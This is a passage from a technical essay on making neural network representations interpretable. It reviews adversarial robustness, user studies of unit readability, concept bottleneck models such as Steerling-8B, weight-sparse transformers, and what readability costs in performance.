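where c grows with the strength of the attack. With c = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, but a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.14. Directions with little natural variation therefore lose most of their weight, although they can be very informative.

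Suppose two classes have means of ±1 and a variance of 1 along one direction, and means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01 along another. The standard classifier is right 99% of the time and the robust one 91%. If an attacker can move each input by a distance of 0.3, accuracy falls to 33% for the standard classifier and 77% for the robust one.

Robustness need not reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find that classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce the error on normal handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But where accuracy does fall, the robust network does not use some of the information that an ordinary network uses. Its units may be easier to interpret, but they are a poor guide to the ordinary network.

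## Whether these properties together make a representation readable

As defined so far, separation, smoothness, monotonic response and robustness overlap. A monotonic response to a single factor includes separation, and so does robustness to other factors. To compare the four, we will use "monotonic" to mean only that a unit's activation moves in one direction as a factor grows and everything else stays fixed, and "robust" to mean only that imperceptible changes to the picture barely change the activation.

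Each disc code below has three of the four properties and lacks the fourth, so no property follows from the other three. In the last three rows, brightness has its own unit.

| Disc code | Separated | Smooth | Monotonic | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20-degree rotated code | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A size unit that is nearly flat for medium sizes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Size as a point on three quarters of a circle | yes | yes | no | yes |
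| A size unit that also adds up corner pixels | yes | yes | yes | no |

The nearly flat unit equals 0.01 s₁ for sizes between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range it rises steeply with size, from −1 at the bottom of the size scale and up to 1 at the top. Changing the unit from −0.005 to 0.005 therefore changes the decoded disc's size by half the scale.

The circular code represents size with two units, cos(135° × s₁) and sin(135° × s₁). The cosine is 0.59 at both −0.4 and 0.4, and the sine is 0.81 at both 0.4 and 0.93.

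The unit that adds up corner pixels equals s₁ plus half the sum of 500 corner pixels. Those pixels are black in every disc picture, so the unit gives the correct size for every normal disc. But brightening each of them by 1/255 raises the unit by almost 1.

### What the four properties leave out

A code can have all four properties and still be hard for a person to interpret. Separation depends on which factors are listed, so the rotated disc code would have all four properties if the list contained the two mixtures of size and brightness that its units measure. Listing size and brightness themselves is better only because people have words for them.

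A readable code needs factors that its reader can name. Whitney imagines a set of videos in which every pixel changes hue in proportion to the number of characters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled code would track that number, but people would find a table of English names and colour changes easier to understand.

The network must also use the units. As with probes, a person can read a unit perfectly and still learn nothing about the network's decisions if later layers don't use it.

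Researchers can miss this problem because they use the word "feature" in several ways. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: directions found by a sparse autoencoder, components that later computation depends on, and properties of the data, such as "is a noun". A direction can match a property of the data even if the network doesn't depend on that direction.

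Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warned in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that sparse autoencoders may learn more about the data set than about the network's computation. They trained autoencoders to preserve the network's output probabilities when the reconstructions replace the original activations. These autoencoders accounted for more of the network's performance with fewer features, and the features were no harder to interpret.

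A person also has to be able to keep track of the units. Whitney describes a weather model that represents the world in detail, down to individual butterflies. A butterfly's unit could be separate, easy to understand and even slightly useful for the forecast, but a model with a unit for every such detail would be unreadable. Whether a person can keep track depends on how many units they have to consider at once, so a dictionary of a million features can still be manageable if only a few are active on any input.

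A score calculated only from a code and the factors cannot show whether the code meets these three conditions, because that also depends on the reader and the rest of the network.

### People at the sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could control a decoder through its units. Each participant saw a target picture beside one decoded from the current code. They moved a slider for each unit until the pictures matched closely enough, and could skip a target after 30 seconds.

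Ross and colleagues compared three models on each of two data sets, one of simple shapes and one of curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. The models were a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose units were the true factors. Each model had five units, and 15 online participants per data set tried all three.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched |
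|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |

This is good evidence that separation helps people, at least with five units and factors that are easy to see. It also suggests that separation is not enough, because participants failed to match a quarter of the shapes even when every unit was a true factor.

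Ross and colleagues also tried an easier test, in which participants studied examples and then judged whether one unit's value was low, medium or high. For the curves, participants did better with the plain autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%). One reason was that the wave's phase is circular, so its lowest and highest values produce almost the same curve. Participants who described their thinking aloud said they matched pictures by eye without trying to work out what the unit meant, so passing this test is weak evidence of understanding.

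On handwritten digits, which have no list of true factors, participants matched 38% of the targets with a plain autoencoder and 62% with a model trained to make its units independent. They did best, at 73%, with a version also trained on digit labels. Interviewees independently described one of that version's units as the "number", "digit" or "class".

Doubling this model's units from five to ten hardly changed how many targets online participants matched, but interviewees' average rating of how well they understood the units fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Each average came from only five people, so this is modest evidence that the number of units matters. Ross and colleagues suggest that a representation with 100 units may be inherently uninterpretable because working memory is limited, unless people need to consider only a few units at a time.

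The comparison on digits probably understates the differences between models, because it excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. With ten units, 88% of participants remained for the model with labels but only 42% for the plain autoencoder.

### Predicting what activates a unit

The sliders test whether people can predict what changing a unit will do, whereas *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether they can predict what will activate it. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image classifiers.

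When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of one million. Neither more parameters nor more training images made units easier to understand, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest.

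The 80% figure also overstates how readable the units were, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, performance fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images. Mixed units, such as the pentagon unit that looks like a lamp detector but also responds to dogs, could produce this result, but the experiment did not test whether the units were mixed.

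Adversarial training made synthetic images significantly more helpful, in line with the clearer visualisations that Engstrom and colleagues found, but photographs were still more helpful. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it, so sparse activity alone is a poor sign that a person can read a unit.

### Giving units their meaning with labels

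A concept bottleneck makes a network decide from units that represent labelled concepts. In the standard design, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), one function computes the concepts from the input, c = φ(x), and another predicts the answer from the concepts, y = ψ(c). Training minimises the sum of the errors in the answer and the concepts, so it needs labels for both. The design provides nameable factors, because people choose the concepts, and makes the network use them, because the answer depends on nothing else.

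The labels do not guarantee separation. Suppose the bottleneck has a single unit c, labelled "size", and the network gives c as its answer, but the correct answer is s₁ + s₂. If c = s₁ + εs₂ and brightness has variance v, the total error is

(1 − ε)²v + λε²v

where λ is the weight of the concept error. The minimum is at ε = 1/(1 + λ). Even at λ = 9, the unit becomes s₁ + 0.1 s₂, because a little brightness improves the answer more than it worsens the match with the label.

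Keeping brightness out of the unit altogether would make the answer less accurate. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this loss of accuracy as a common problem with strict bottlenecks. Some designs add a second path for unlabelled information and train it not to carry the labelled concepts. Others represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Both can recover accuracy but also let through information that the labels do not describe.

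Concept whitening makes a layer's units uncorrelated, with equal variances, and then uses labels to rotate them so that each axis points towards examples of one concept. Labels are needed to choose the rotation because every rotation leaves whitened units uncorrelated. For the linear case, Łazęcka and Szczurek give the best rotation as VUᵀ. Here UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix of covariances between the whitened units and the labelled properties. For the rotated disc code, whitening only rescales the units, and this rotation turns the axes back by 20 degrees.

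Concept whitening need not lose any information, because the next layer can reverse both of its steps. But it cannot undo superposition, and because its units are uncorrelated, they cannot perfectly match concepts that are correlated.

Labels are expensive, but a language model can now supply many of them. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a system that automatically labels text with more than 33,000 concepts, and applied it to over a trillion tokens. They used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer just before its output. The model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and unnamed parts. People can also strengthen or suppress a concept directly.

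The concept layer imposed a small, fixed penalty across a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of their predictions through them. This does not contradict the findings of Zimmermann and colleagues, whose models were not trained to make their units readable. However, the layers before the concept layer form an ordinary transformer, so a person can see that a concept raised a word's score but not how the model detected the concept.

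### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable without labels. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

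They measured readability by circuit size. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of units (the circuit) that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. At the same overall performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

One circuit predicts the matching quotation mark to close a string, using 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

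Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and treats the result as the nesting depth. But this average also depends on length. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, while one among ten gives 0.1, so a long nested list can look shallower than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A "nesting depth" unit that also responds to length doesn't separate the two properties, but a person who knows how the network computes it can predict when it will mislead.

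The circuits may not show what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits. He then tested the search method on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

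Some units also changed meaning once the search had removed the others. One was active on women's names in the circuit but on men's names in the full model. In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model usually got these right. Drori concludes that the search method is at fault and that the results are not evidence against sparse training itself.

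In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by removing one weight at a time from the full model. A language model then wrote a short rule describing where the weight mattered, such as at the words "import" and "from". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. A rule counted as good if restoring the weight recovered at least 75% of its effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

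The rules held up reliably on new text for 15.0% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. Most non-zero weights still had no reliable rule, perhaps partly because the rules could refer only to nearby words. The rules also don't explain what a weight computes, since they describe only when it matters.

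### Training a model together with its dictionary

Another way to make a network use readable features is to include a sparse dictionary in its training. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* describes a small language model with sparse autoencoders before and after each of its four blocks. Training adds a penalty to the usual prediction error to encourage activations that the autoencoders can represent with about ten active features. The researchers say the method needs more reliable improvements and further technical advances before it can help interpret leading models.

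In Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer, activations must pass through a sparse code before they enter each feed-forward block, so the block receives only what the dictionary can express. Because a learned dictionary at every layer would take too much memory, they used fixed directions that are calculated from each feature's index number when needed. The directions are all nearly perpendicular to one another, with dot products of at most about 0.045 in the larger model.

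The features detected known properties at least as well as those of an autoencoder trained afterwards, and did better in tests of steering and absorption. However, most had one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative. Such a unit does not respond monotonically to one nameable factor, so Mack and colleagues counted its positive and negative values as two features.

Adapting an existing model to its autoencoder takes less compute. A model performs worse when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, small changes to the model's weights reduced this loss in performance by 30% to 55%.

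Training pressure can also produce features that look readable while the information moves elsewhere. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of blocking the direction along which a model would learn a concept during training. If the data require the concept, the model eventually finds another way to express it. Goodfire concludes that methods should avoid working against gradient descent, but the essay reports no measurements that test this.

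### What readability costs

The table compares four methods whose developers report a price.

| Method | What it constrains | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | All weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for the same ability |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion parameters | The input to every feed-forward block | 8 to 14 times the training cost for similar ability |
| Steerling-8B | One layer before the output | Within about 10% of the benchmark average of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power |
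| Sparse attention, up to 7 billion parameters | Which positions exchange information | No increase in the original training loss |

The last row comes from Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They continued training existing models with a penalty on connections between positions, and found that about 0.4% of the connections were enough to keep the models' original performance, which the training required.

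Methods that constrain more of a model's computation seem to reduce its performance more. This comparison is rough because the methods differ in many other ways and their developers measure different kinds of performance loss. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, reports that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse on large, complex tasks. Later results from Steerling-8B suggest that the loss can be small when only one layer is constrained. Smooth InfoMax made the representation smoother but also lost a few percentage points of accuracy.

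Gao and colleagues expect their method to remain too inefficient for leading models, and they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest using sparse models to study existing models. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark unit and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quotation mark.

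Networks may already have some readable structure without special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used these neurons to trace circuits. But a circuit with few neurons is readable only if a person can tell what each neuron means.

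### Whether separated codes generalise better

Łazęcka and Szczurek list better generalisation among the promised benefits of disentangled codes. If these codes did work better on new data, that could justify the effort of training them.

Separation makes no difference to some learners. A linear predictor with ordinary weight decay learns the same function from the aligned and rotated disc codes, since rotation changes neither its error nor its penalty. A learner biased toward using few units may benefit from separation. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, the penalty for predicting size is 28% higher on the rotated code, which makes the correct answer harder to learn from few examples.

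The experimental evidence is also mixed. Locatello and colleagues could not confirm that more disentangled codes let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. Sheppard and colleagues made a small transformer generalise much sooner, but did not measure whether its units matched single factors.

Whitney found a clearer advantage in a network with several small functions and a controller that learned to choose one for each input. After the network had learned several tasks, further training on one of them hardly affected its performance on the others, while an ordinary network forgot them. This shows that separate mechanisms can protect what a network has already learned, but not that giving each factor its own unit helps with new data.
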